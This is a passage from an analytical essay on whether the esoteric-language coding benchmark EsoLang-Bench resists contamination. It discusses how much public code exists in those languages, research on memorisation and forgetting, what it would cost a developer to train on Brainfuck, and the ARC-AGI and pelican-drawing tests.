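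Public code also exists outside GitHub. GitLab's *Projects with this topic* lists more Brainfuck interpreters. Pressey (2018) distributes the reference version of Befunge-93 from a separate site, with a folder of programs by various contributors, and GitHub has a mirror of the project. Cristofani's *some brainfuck fluff* is a personal collection of Brainfuck programs, including a bubble sort and `dbfi`, a Brainfuck interpreter written in Brainfuck. The GitHub collection that contains `primes.bf` also has a file with the same name and purpose as `dbfi`, so at least one of Cristofani's programs has probably spread beyond his site.

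Wikis, puzzle sites and forums are likely to matter more than other code hosts. Rosetta Code, a wiki, collects solutions to the same standard tasks in as many languages as possible, which is close to the design of EsoLang-Bench. On Stack Exchange's Code Golf site, people compete to solve small problems in as few characters as possible, often in esoteric languages. Model developers usually get such pages from general web text collections rather than code collections, so even a perfect count of GitHub files would leave them out.

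Some of this code is very short. On the GitHub page for the `befunge` tag, one project's entire description is:

```
5567*.+,@
```

This is a working Befunge program. It puts four digits on the stack, multiplies 6 by 7, prints 42, adds the two remaining fives to make 10 (the character code for a new line), prints that and stops. A model trained on the page's text would have trained on a complete program that no count of Befunge files would include.

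### Counting files and searching text

Counting the files or bytes in each language would measure rarity better than counting repositories. Open code collections make this possible. The best known are The Stack, which the BigCode research project released in 2022, and The Stack v2, which followed in 2024 and draws on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. Both cover hundreds of languages and sort their files by language. Sharma and Chopra's scarcity figures are all repository counts, so they don't show how much code in the five languages either collection contains.

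Such a count would solve the problem of repository size but not that of wrong labels, because both collections rely on Linguist's list of file endings or on similar rules. Byte counts can also mislead, because Brainfuck programs are often far longer than Python programs for the same task. A thousand bytes of Brainfuck may therefore contain much less problem-solving than a thousand bytes of Python. Counting distinct programs, after removing duplicates and machine-generated code, would be more informative than counting files or bytes.

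Searching the text of a training collection gives a better measure of rarity, since it can find programs on web pages as well as in code files. Spiesberger and colleagues showed that such a search is practical by finding duplicates of benchmark problems in the data for Olmo 3. Giagnorio and colleagues ran a simpler check on Gleam and MoonBit code they had collected for training. They removed every file containing a function that shared a name with one in their benchmarks, then looked for any eight consecutive words or symbols from the benchmark tasks. One of them inspected each match to decide whether it was a real leak.

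This method would need changes for esoteric languages. A sequence of eight symbols is too short for Brainfuck, because unrelated programs share many short sequences, so a researcher would have to search for longer ones. In Befunge, the printing loop `>:#,_@` from the Hello World program is unusual enough to search for. Shakespeare programs print with the phrase "Speak your mind", which also appears in ordinary English, so a search would have to combine it with other features, such as numbered acts and scenes. Whitespace is the hardest case because software that prepares web pages for training often tidies up spaces and line breaks, which would destroy a Whitespace program. A search would then find nothing, but the model couldn't have learned from the program either.

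For closed models, all of these measures show what a developer could have collected, but not what the developer kept or how often the model trained on it. A developer can use only part of an open collection. StarCoder, for example, was trained on only 86 of the 358 languages in The Stack. A developer can also train on code that no public collection contains, including code it has bought or generated.

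The same limit applies to Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, the two models in the May results that anyone can download, because the downloads don't include their training data. A stronger test of premise 1 would use a model such as Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can search. Researchers could count the Brainfuck programs in that data, look for solutions to the 80 problems, and compare the model's scores on problems with and without a close match. This would measure exposure instead of guessing at it, though the result would apply directly only to that model.

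## How much data a model needs to learn a rare language or memorise an answer

The scarcity ratio compares a rare language with Python, but it doesn't show whether there is enough code for a model to learn the language or memorise an answer. Learning the language requires many different programs that together cover its grammar and common techniques, whereas memorising an answer requires seeing the same program many times.

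### Two languages that models hardly knew

The best evidence on learning comes from Giagnorio and colleagues, who tested models in Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam reached version 1.0 in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler came out that December. Both are practical rather than esoteric languages and look much like mainstream ones. For example, a MoonBit function starts with almost the same line as a Rust function.

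The team translated 154 HumanEval problems, 355 MBPP problems and 227 harder problems into both languages. The harder problems came from McEval, a test that covers 40 languages. Each prompt described a function and gave its first line, and the model had to write the rest. The four models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B, all old by the standards of late 2026. The table shows the percentage of programs for the harder problems that passed every test, averaged over ten runs.

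| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | Lowest and highest score of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70–89 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59–86 |
| R | 981,000 | 40–80 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55–69 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27–84 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45–73 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28–52 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0–1 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1 |

Scores fall much more slowly than the amount of code, then drop abruptly to almost zero. Python has 968 times as many repositories as Racket, but its average score is only about twice as high. Gleam has about an eighth as many repositories as Racket, and the models almost never succeeded in it. The gap between Gleam and Racket was probably larger at the latest known training cutoff. So a ratio of about 1,000, the minimum that Sharma and Chopra gave in March, doesn't prevent models from solving problems in a language. Even the weakest of these models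 solved more than a quarter of the hard problems in Racket.

A model's performance in a language depends on more than the amount of code available. On average, the models did better in Lua than in R, even though R is more common, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua is more like Python. In Haskell, o3-mini scored 84% and Qwen 3 scored 27%, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language.

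Most failures in the two new languages were syntax errors. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam, were not valid code. In most of the better-known languages, the share was below 10%.

### Teaching the models with a few hundred repositories

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models the languages with the little code available. The most effective method was further pre-training, which continues a model's original training on new text:

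1. They collected Gleam code from 2,159 repositories and MoonBit code from 262, keeping only recent code because both languages were still changing.
2. They removed files that overlapped with the test problems and added the official documentation. This left 28.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.
3. They took a base model, cut the text into pieces of 2,048 tokens and trained the model to predict each next token. It went through the whole collection five times. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

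A base model continues text but often doesn't follow instructions well. Developers normally fix this with more training, which is expensive and uses data they rarely publish. The team avoided that cost with simple arithmetic. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publishes a base version and an instruction-following version of the same model, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting the base weights leaves the changes that instruction training made, and these can be added to the model that has learned Gleam:

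```
new model = base model trained on Gleam
            + (instruction model − original base model)
```

No further training is needed. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, again as the percentage of programs that passed. The first three rows are for the instruction-following version.

| Method | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
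| No help | 6.5 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Short manual in the prompt | 15.6 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| Training on documented functions only | 24.7 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 10.9 |
| Further pre-training of the base version | 33.0 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus instruction weights | 56.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 32.6 |

The team also used both methods on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. The average score on the hard problems across the two models and two languages was about 15% after further pre-training and just above 25% after adding the instruction weights.

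The manual in the second row covered every feature the test problems required, which is more help than a programmer would normally have, but it did little for the hard problems. This matters for EsoLang-Bench, where a model gets most of its help from the documentation in the prompt.

These results suggest that the ratio of Python repositories to a rare language's repositories is a poor guide to how hard the language is for a model to learn. Python has about 82,000 times as many repositories as the 262 that supplied the MoonBit code. Sharma and Chopra report a lower ratio, 62,236, for Shakespeare, their rarest language, although they counted tags. Yet after training on 13.7 million tokens, a model that had solved almost none of the hard problems solved a quarter of them, and a third with the instruction weights.

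More data didn't mean better results either. MoonBit had half as many tokens as Gleam, but after further pre-training the model scored twice as high on the hard problems in MoonBit as in Gleam. Giagnorio and colleagues note that MoonBit's designers meant it to be easy for AI systems to use. Its similarity to Rust probably helps too, since a model that knows Rust has less to learn. Brainfuck and Unlambda have no popular relative, so they would presumably take more examples to learn than MoonBit did.

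Whether enough code exists to learn the five esoteric languages probably depends on the language. The MoonBit training set is roughly 40 megabytes, assuming about three bytes per token, while the large Whitespace collection on GitHub is only 2.27 megabytes. Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare may therefore have too little public code for a model to learn them in this way. Brainfuck is harder to judge, because nobody has published how much distinct Brainfuck code exists.

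The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary training, because the model went through the MoonBit code five times, at the end of its training and with nothing else mixed in. A developer who gathers public code in bulk would scatter the same 13.7 million tokens among trillions of others. The experiment doesn't show that a model would learn MoonBit from this kind of incidental exposure, which is what Premise 1 is about.

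### How many copies a model needs to memorise an answer

Researchers measure memorisation by putting test items into the training data a known number of times. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The largest had 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

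Models trained on up to ten copies of the problem set scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum, but the models had not become better at mathematics. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought scores back down to the level of models that had never trained on the set.

Schaeffer and colleagues also detected the effect of a much smaller amount of contamination by measuring how well each model predicted the official solutions, token by token. After training on a single copy, almost every model predicted them better than the team estimated it could with any amount of uncontaminated data. Contamination can therefore improve a model's predictions of an answer with far less exposure than the model needs to write the answer out.

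Long answers are harder to recite because the model can go wrong at every token. The effect depends on temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks each token. With 316 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and removed nearly all of its accuracy on solutions of 400 tokens. Scores hardly changed below a temperature of about 0.56. Sharma and Chopra ran their main tests at 0.2, so randomness would not have stopped a model from reciting a Brainfuck program, but length might have. A model is much less likely to reproduce the 24,500-byte program that Claude Opus 4.6 generated for E04 than a one-line program.

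Fewer copies are enough when the model only has to choose an answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice and similar questions, on which a model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Four copies raised the score of a model with 774 million parameters by about 15 points. The figure of about 100 copies is a better comparison for a code benchmark, because the model has to write a whole program.

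Larger models need fewer copies, though. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger model remembered more at every number of copies. On some tests, a single copy raised its accuracy. The leading models of 2026 are presumably far larger, so 100 copies is probably too high an estimate for them, but these experiments don't show by how much.

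### Forgetting

The effect of early training examples also fades, because each later step adjusts the weights to fit new text and a common setting called weight decay keeps shrinking the old values.

Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions near the start of a small model's training and then continued with fresh text. After 100 tokens of fresh text per parameter, five times the common rule of thumb for training, the model had no advantage even on questions that had appeared 144 times. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, four copies of the questions raised scores by 17 points, but 87% of the gain disappeared within the first 13% of the remaining training. Many current models are trained on more than ten times the rule-of-thumb amount, so they may well have lost answers that appeared only early in training.

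Experiments differ on which timing of copies during training leaves the strongest memory. Wei and colleagues found that a model remembered most when all the copies came in the last quarter of training. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues found that copies spread evenly through training had a larger final effect than copies near the end, and Bordt and colleagues report the same. In all three studies, a burst of early copies had the smallest effect.

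A model is therefore unlikely to remember a rare-language program that appears in only one repository. It is more likely to remember one that appears on hundreds of pages, because developers shuffle their data and the copies would be spread throughout pre-training. A solution in the post-training data would also be more likely to be remembered, because little training would remain to overwrite it.

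### Number of copies or share of the data

The ratio to Python would be more useful if a program's share of the training data mattered rather than the number of copies, and there is evidence that it does. Wei and colleagues trained models of the same size on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts. The models trained on more data remembered less on nearly every task.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies learned hardly any of the biographies until the biographies' share of the mixture passed a threshold, and then learned them quickly. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped, even though it repeated each biography more often. The threshold was lower for larger models. A calculation task showed a similar jump, so the pattern may not be limited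 to facts. A threshold would fit the sudden collapse between Racket and Gleam, but that comparison involves different languages and only a rough measure of training data.

Other results suggest that the number of copies matters too. Bordt and colleagues also trained a series of models in which the amount of text grew in step with the number of parameters. The largest model had about 13 times as much training data as the smallest, so four copies of a question made up about one-thirteenth as large a share of it. The benefit from those four copies still rose from 6 points to almost 16, because the larger model's greater capacity more than offset the dilution.

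The choice between counting copies and measuring their share of the training data makes an enormous difference at the scale of current models. The largest model of Schaeffer and colleagues trained on about 7 billion tokens, while Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion. The equivalent of 100 copies in the first model would be more than 200,000 in Llama 3 if only the share mattered, but still 100 if only the number mattered. The truth is probably somewhere between, and it depends on the model's size. Either way, the amount of Python matters only as part of the total, so an estimate based on the total amount of training data would be better than a ratio to Python.

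### Memorising in a language the model doesn't know

Rarity could also protect a benchmark because a model that knows nothing about a language may be unable to memorise answers in it.

Kocyigit and colleagues tested this in machine translation, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted test sentences and their translations into the training data 1, 10 or 100 times. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. For well-documented languages such as German and Russian, the insertions raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9.

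They then did the same for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. With 100 copies instead of none, the larger model's score for translating into English rose from 0.1 to 0.7 for Acehnese and from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof, but fell from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba. The model could reproduce almost none of the answers, even after training on each one 100 times.

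If this held for programming languages, it would be the strongest support for premise 3, because even a leaked solution would help a model little. But it probably applies only when a language is almost absent from the training data. Among the languages that the models did know, the same copies helped more with translation out of English, where the models were weaker, than with translation into English. Contamination may therefore inflate a model's scores most in a language it knows only slightly. Brainfuck seems to be such a language, because models have trained on some of it but write it badly, and its eight symbols are ordinary punctuation marks.

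The effect of a leak also depends on whether the problem and its answer appear together. In these experiments, sentences without their translations, or translations without the original sentences, had small and inconsistent effects. Yang and colleagues found the same for code, where even training on both a task and its answer didn't help the large models significantly if the two had appeared separately. A Brainfuck program in a folder with no explanation may therefore inflate benchmark scores less than its presence suggests, because nothing connects it to the wording of a test problem.

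### "Hello World" in Brainfuck

The standard first program has everything that makes an answer easy to memorise: it is short, it is on a great many pages, and it always has the same label. Problem E01 is to print "Hello World!", and one widely copied Brainfuck solution is 106 characters long:

```
++++++++[>++++[>++>+++>+++>+<<<<-]>+>+>->>+[<]<-]>>.
>---.+++++++..+++.>>.<-.<.+++.------.--------.>>+.>++.
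```

The nested loops at the start put numbers close to the required character codes into several cells. The rest of the program adjusts those numbers slightly and prints the letters. A beginner working from the documentation would more likely build each letter separately, as in the program that prints the letter A. If a model produced exactly these 106 characters, the obvious explanation would be that it had copied them.

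The number of public copies of this Hello World program is unknown. Interpreters often include a Hello World program as a test. If one in ten of the 2,028 GitHub repositories tagged `brainfuck` had this one, there would be about 200 copies, not counting forks, tutorials and wikis. That is more than enough for a model to memorise the program if 100 copies are needed, but far too few if 200,000 are. Removing duplicate pages from the training data would remove few of these copies, because the program appears within pages that are otherwise different.

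Researchers could settle this for a particular model by asking it for the program with no documentation in the prompt. The May results can't settle it because every Brainfuck prompt included a Hello World program that the model could copy.

E02, which is to repeat a line of input, has an even shorter standard solution:

```
,[.,]
```

This five-character program reads a character, then prints it and reads the next one until the input runs out. The program is so short that it hardly matters whether a model remembers it or works it out.

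The benchmark has few such problems, but they can account for much of a low score. Without solved examples in the prompt, four of the five models solved two Brainfuck problems each. Sharma and Chopra don't say which two. If E01 was one of them, half of each score could have come from copying.

M08, the Fibonacci problem, is much safer because a model would probably have to adapt the public Fibonacci programs to solve it. The small models in the MATH experiment could not adapt a memorised answer even when only the numbers changed. A larger model might be able to, since training on reworded problems improved Olmo 3's results on the originals.

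### Whether problems learned in one language help in another

Testing a model in a rare language does not remove its earlier exposure to the problems, so it matters how much familiarity with a problem in Python raises a score in Brainfuck. A direct test would train a model on Python solutions to half of a problem set and then test it on both halves in another language, but the available evidence is less direct.

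Knowing a problem seems to help a model very little when it can't write the language. HumanEval solutions are widely available online, and the four models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested solved 89% to 97% of the problems in Python. They solved only 5% to 13% of the same problems in Gleam and MoonBit, where they usually couldn't write valid code.

Some of the successes they did have show how an answer can carry over. One MoonBit task was to compute the volume of a cube:

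```
fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int {
  return l * l * l;
}
```

The prompt supplied the first line, and the second would be equally correct in Java or Rust, so a model can write it without knowing any MoonBit. Knowing a closely related language can also help. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in Pyth, a very compact language based on Python, where solved examples in the prompt raised the score from 16.7% to 30.8%. In the five languages Sharma and Chopra tested themselves, which have no such relative, examples added 0.8 points on average.

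Familiarity with a problem may help a model more once it has learned the language. After further pre-training and the addition of the instruction weights, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 56% of the HumanEval problems in Gleam and 26% of those in the hard set, a gap of 30 points. In Python, the gap for the instruction-following version was 19 points. The wider gap in Gleam could be due to greater exposure to HumanEval or to harder problems requiring more knowledge of the language. Telling these explanations apart would require new problems that are as easy as HumanEval's.

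Whether knowledge carries over also seems to depend on how varied the training examples were. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, into a model's training data in one format and tested the model in another. It did worse on those questions than on ones it hadn't trained on. By contrast, when training data contained many paraphrases of a person's biography, a model could answer questions about that person in forms it hadn't trained on.

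Fibonacci programs are more like the biographies because they exist in many languages and versions. A model that can write working Brainfuck can probably apply the familiar method to M08.

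## Whether it pays to train a model on a rare language

Little Brainfuck code is public, which limits what a model learns by accident, but a developer could generate more. Premise 2 is that no developer would bother, because nobody deploys software written in Brainfuck. Whether this is true depends on what the training would cost and what a better score would be worth.

### Costs and benefits

A developer has a financial reason to train on a rare language if the benefits exceed the costs:

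```
D + S > G + C + H
```

| Term | Meaning | Assumption in EsoLang-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| D | Deployment value: what customers would pay for the skill | Negligible |
| S | Score value: what a better result brings in publicity, sales or prizes | Left out, so in effect zero |
| G | Cost of obtaining the training data, including staff time | No estimate |
| C | Cost of the computing power for training | No estimate |
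| H | Harm to the model's other skills | Harmful in March, not mentioned in May |

If both benefits are zero, any cost makes the training irrational, so Sharma and Chopra don't need to estimate the costs. Setting D to zero is reasonable for Brainfuck, although some languages with little public code are valuable inside companies. Setting S to zero is harder to defend, because a developer who wants a higher score doesn't care whether anyone uses Brainfuck. In their review of earlier work, Sharma and Chopra apply Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks. Under this law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, which they do only if they gain something from a higher number.

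The inequality leaves out opportunity cost, which counts in their favour. An engineer who spends a month on Brainfuck can't spend that month on Rust, so a developer may turn down a profitable project because others would earn more. How much this matters depends on the size of the project.

### What 100 million tokens would cost

A set of 100,000 Brainfuck programs averaging 1,000 tokens each would contain 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training corpus. That is about seven times as much text as Giagnorio and colleagues used to teach a model MoonBit. Brainfuck is probably harder to learn than MoonBit, but the quantity is realistic.

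According to the blogger Willison (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10 per million output tokens in November 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20. At these prices, the programs would cost $1,000 with either of the first two models or $2,000 with Opus. A model such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Willison (2026) listed at $1.50 per million output tokens in March, would do the job for less.

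These figures assume that the model writes each program correctly without reasoning first. Current models often reason at length before answering, and users pay for those tokens too. When Willison (2026) asked Gemini 4 Hydrogen for one drawing at its highest effort setting, the model used 31,477 tokens, which cost 23.61 cents. The last two rows of the table assume that a Brainfuck program takes the same number of tokens.

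| Assumption | Tokens bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program only, at $1.50 per million | 100 million | $150 |
| Program only, at $10 per million | 100 million | $1,000 |
| Program only, at $20 per million | 100 million | $2,000 |
| With long reasoning, at $7.50 per million | 3.1 billion | $23,600 |
| The same, if one program in ten works | 31 billion | $236,000 |

The computing power for training adds little to the cost. If that cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, 0.001% more data would add $1,000 to a $100 million training run, and five passes over the programs would add $5,000. Data spread this thinly through pre-training might teach the model very little, so a developer would probably use it near the end of pre-training or in post-training. Rewarding the model for working programs would cost more, because the model has to write many attempts.

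In the cheaper cases, staff time could easily cost more than the tokens. But the developer wouldn't have to build software to check the answers, because Sharma and Chopra have put interpreters and scoring scripts for these five languages on GitHub for anyone to use. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, describes such checkers in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as an expensive part of extending AI to a new field.

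The project might therefore cost between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand dollars. That is far too much to spend on a skill with no value, but one team at a large AI company could probably spend it without a business case. The argument that engineers have better things to do is also weaker for a project this small.

### Whether a little Brainfuck harms other coding

If training on Brainfuck made a model worse at Python, H could outweigh everything else in the inequality, because Python is one of the skills that customers pay for. Sharma and Chopra claimed in March that such harm occurs, but they gave no data. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training two copies of a model, one with the Brainfuck programs and one without, and comparing them on mainstream languages.

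The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect much harm from including Brainfuck in pre-training. At 0.001% of the corpus, it would make up one token in 100,000, so each token would need a disproportionately large effect to do much damage. In the May results, four leading models each solved at least 79 of the 80 problems in Python, and these models had presumably trained on whatever Brainfuck their developers' web collections contained. Their scores rule out serious damage, but the problems are too easy in Python to reveal a small loss.

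Harm is more plausible in post-training, where there is less data and the same programs make up a larger share of it. In the MBPP experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, only the reworded problems clearly changed the HumanEval score, and they improved it. But all of the training was in Python, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether post-training on a rare language does harm.

Training on a rare language might also help, because a model that practises tracking memory cells could get better at following the state of any program. This too is untested. For now, H could be slightly positive, zero or negative, so it can't support a claim that training on Brainfuck is irrational.

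### Inclusion without a decision

A developer can also train on a rare language without ever deciding to. Large collections of web pages and public code contain some Brainfuck by default, so for pre-training the practical question is whether it pays to take it out. A developer would do so only if

```
harm avoided > cost of finding and removing the code
```

Removing Brainfuck from training data is rarely worth the trouble, because the language is awkward to identify and probably does very little harm. Developers have little commercial interest in it, so they are unlikely to deliberately train on it or remove it.

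Training data may not include a rare language by default. Some developers, including StarCoder's, choose which languages to keep from a code collection, and filters that remove low-quality text may discard Brainfuck files because they are made up of punctuation marks. The amount of Brainfuck that remains probably varies a lot between developers.

Error rates don't reliably show which languages were in a model's training data. In the May results, interpreters rejected 12% to 20% of the models' Brainfuck programs as invalid, compared with 88% to 95% in Unlambda and all of them in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra take this as a sign that models have learned the surface form of the more common languages. However, the only way to write an invalid Brainfuck program is to leave a bracket unmatched, and the documentation in the prompt explains this, so a model with no previous exposure to Brainfuck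 could do as well.

Publishing a benchmark adds to the material that developers collect by default. Sharma and Chopra say their release will include the problems, the tests, reference solutions and every program the models wrote in the experiments. With five models, five prompting methods, five languages and 80 problems, that is at least 10,000 programs, nearly all of them wrong. The reference solutions matter more, because they cover most of the problems in all five languages. A company could collect them even if none of its staff had heard of EsoLang-Bench.

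Judging by the experiments on memorisation, one copy of each solution would probably have little effect on a score, but people often copy public datasets. Sharma and Chopra ask developers to use the 80 problems only for evaluation, which may discourage deliberate training but won't stop scrapers from collecting them.

### What a famous score is worth

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies use coding scores to promote new models and their customers use them to choose tools. Most coding benchmarks test skills that customers want anyway, so it is hard to tell whether a company trained its model for the score or for the skill. Two tests of skills with almost no market give a better idea of what a score alone is worth.

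One is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. There is no market for solved grids, but ARC Prize (2026) is offering $2,000,000 in prizes this year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their models.

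OpenAI's spending gives some idea of how much a developer may value such a score. In December 2024, a preview version of its o3 model scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the public web. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the retail price of the computation for that test run at $456,000, nearly twice the highest figure in the table of token costs. OpenAI presumably paid less, and it may have wanted to learn what the model could do as well as to advertise it.

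OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles to let developers' systems learn the format. But it is a clear case of a developer training on material from a benchmark that tests a skill with no direct market. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the effect on the score is unknown.

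A later comparison doesn't settle it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 model OpenAI eventually released scored 53% at medium effort. OpenAI said it hadn't trained this one directly on ARC-AGI, but it was a different model and used less computing power. (The same post gives the earlier figure as 75% of the whole ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which would be a larger share of the puzzles.)

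According to Nvidia, two of its employees fine-tuned a small model for the 2025 ARC competition and won with 24.03%, ahead of much larger models. They made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. The first prize was $25,000, a trivial sum for Nvidia, but the company publicised the win, and the publicity and technical experience were presumably worth more to it.

There are only suspicions about what other developers have done. ARC Prize believes they have trained leading models on so much ARC-like material that the models need less reasoning to solve the puzzles. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, which is correct for ARC.

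The model had almost certainly trained on ARC data, but that doesn't show that Google set out to raise the score. The puzzles had been public for six years, and ordinary web scraping would have collected them along with many discussions of how to solve them. Chollet and colleagues say they can't determine whether the exposure was intentional or how much it helped.

The second test, which began as a joke, is Simon Willison's request that each new model draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates. The results became so well known that readers began to suspect developers of training models for the test. Willison's main reply, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), is that cheating would be easy to catch, because the same model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. He also quotes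 Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who denies it: "we do not hill climb on svg art".

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran the check Willison had proposed. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, for 1,008 pictures in total. Another model rated each picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of the 48 combinations. After allowing for how hard each combination is to draw, Castillo found that no developer had a significant advantage at drawing pelicans on bicycles.

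All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which happened with no other combination. This may not be a sign of a memorised picture, since 81% of all the bicycle drawings faced right. The study's main weakness is its small size. Its estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

The study also can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, because that would improve every combination. Castillo thinks such general training is more likely, and says that Google does it openly. Google promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro partly on its improved SVG animation, and its Gemini lead Jeff Dean posted a video of a pelican on a bicycle alongside a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car (Willison 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). None of this shows that Google trained on the pelican prompt. SVG drawing also has some commercial use, so the pelican's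 fame may not be why Google invested in it.

EsoLang-Bench is much less famous than either test, so a high score on it is probably worth little today. But this means premise 2 depends on the benchmark staying obscure. A high score will be worth more as more people cite the benchmark as a measure of real reasoning, and a few hundred thousand dollars is not much of a barrier. If developers respond, the pelican case suggests they are more likely to train on Brainfuck in general than on the 80 problems, since general training is harder to detect and easier to defend.

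### How long a weak incentive lasts

Sharma and Chopra's best defence is that a new benchmark isn't well known enough to be worth training for, and that private problems can be introduced before it is. The first point is convincing. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The first version of EsoLang-Bench didn't appear until March 2026, so nobody could have trained those models to do well on it. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the coding agents in the June experiments, which was already on sale in February.

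Any new benchmark has this protection, including one in Python. If the language is useless, developers are also unlikely to have trained heavily on that kind of task for other reasons. By contrast, every developer trains its models on Python exercises, whether or not a particular Python test exists. Premise 2 is therefore probably true for the March, May and June results.

The protection is less secure for later models. Sharma and Chopra expect it to weaken as computing power grows, but publicity may weaken it sooner. Developers of models trained since the spring could have known about the benchmark, unlike developers of the models in the first results. Sharma and Chopra also plan an official leaderboard, which would make a good score more valuable.

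Private problems stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but not from training on Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra say the new problems will come from "the same algorithmic distribution" as the public ones, so a model trained on thousands of similar Brainfuck exercises would do well on both sets. ARC Prize had this problem with its first two benchmarks. Their official scores came from private puzzles, but these were similar enough to the public ones that a developer could prepare with large numbers of puzzles like them. For *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public examples. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard.

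The equivalent for EsoLang-Bench would be a private language. Sharma and Chopra plan a private set that draws on little-known or newly created languages, but the regular updates need not include a new language. They have named three candidates, Malbolge, INTERCAL and Piet. Under the worked example's assumptions, preparing for all three would cost a developer about three times as much as preparing for Brainfuck. A secret, newly invented language would be much harder to target, because a developer could prepare only by training models to learn unfamiliar languages in general.

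## Synthetic and private training data

A repository count covers only published code. Developers can also train models on private code and on synthetic data generated by a program or a model. Either could make Brainfuck common in a model's training data even if it stays rare on GitHub.

A developer who wants more examples in a rare language can compile existing programs into it, or have a model translate programs and keep the translations that pass tests. The developer can also train a model on its own attempts at writing the language, using an interpreter to check them.

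### Compiling C into esoteric languages

A compiler is a program that translates code from one language into another. ELVM, which shinh describes in *ELVM Compiler Infrastructure*, translates the common language C into 60 targets, many of them esoteric languages. It works in two steps:

1. A modified C compiler turns the program into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer. This machine has six registers (slots that each hold one number) and about ten basic operations, such as adding, subtracting, jumping on a condition and reading or printing a character.
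2. A separate component for each target language, called a back end, rewrites those instructions in that language.

A developer could solve M08, the Fibonacci problem, in C and use ELVM to compile the solution to Brainfuck. The number 610 doesn't fit in one Brainfuck cell, but ELVM handles it because most of its back ends work with 24-bit numbers, which go up to about 16.8 million.

ELVM's targets include Brainfuck, Befunge, Whitespace and Unlambda, which are all the EsoLang-Bench languages except Shakespeare. ELVM's own Befunge interpreter mostly follows the older Befunge-93, with a larger grid, so some programs might need changes to run in the benchmark's Befunge-98 interpreter. Shakespeare could be added, since shinh invites new back ends and says writing one "shouldn't be extremely difficult".

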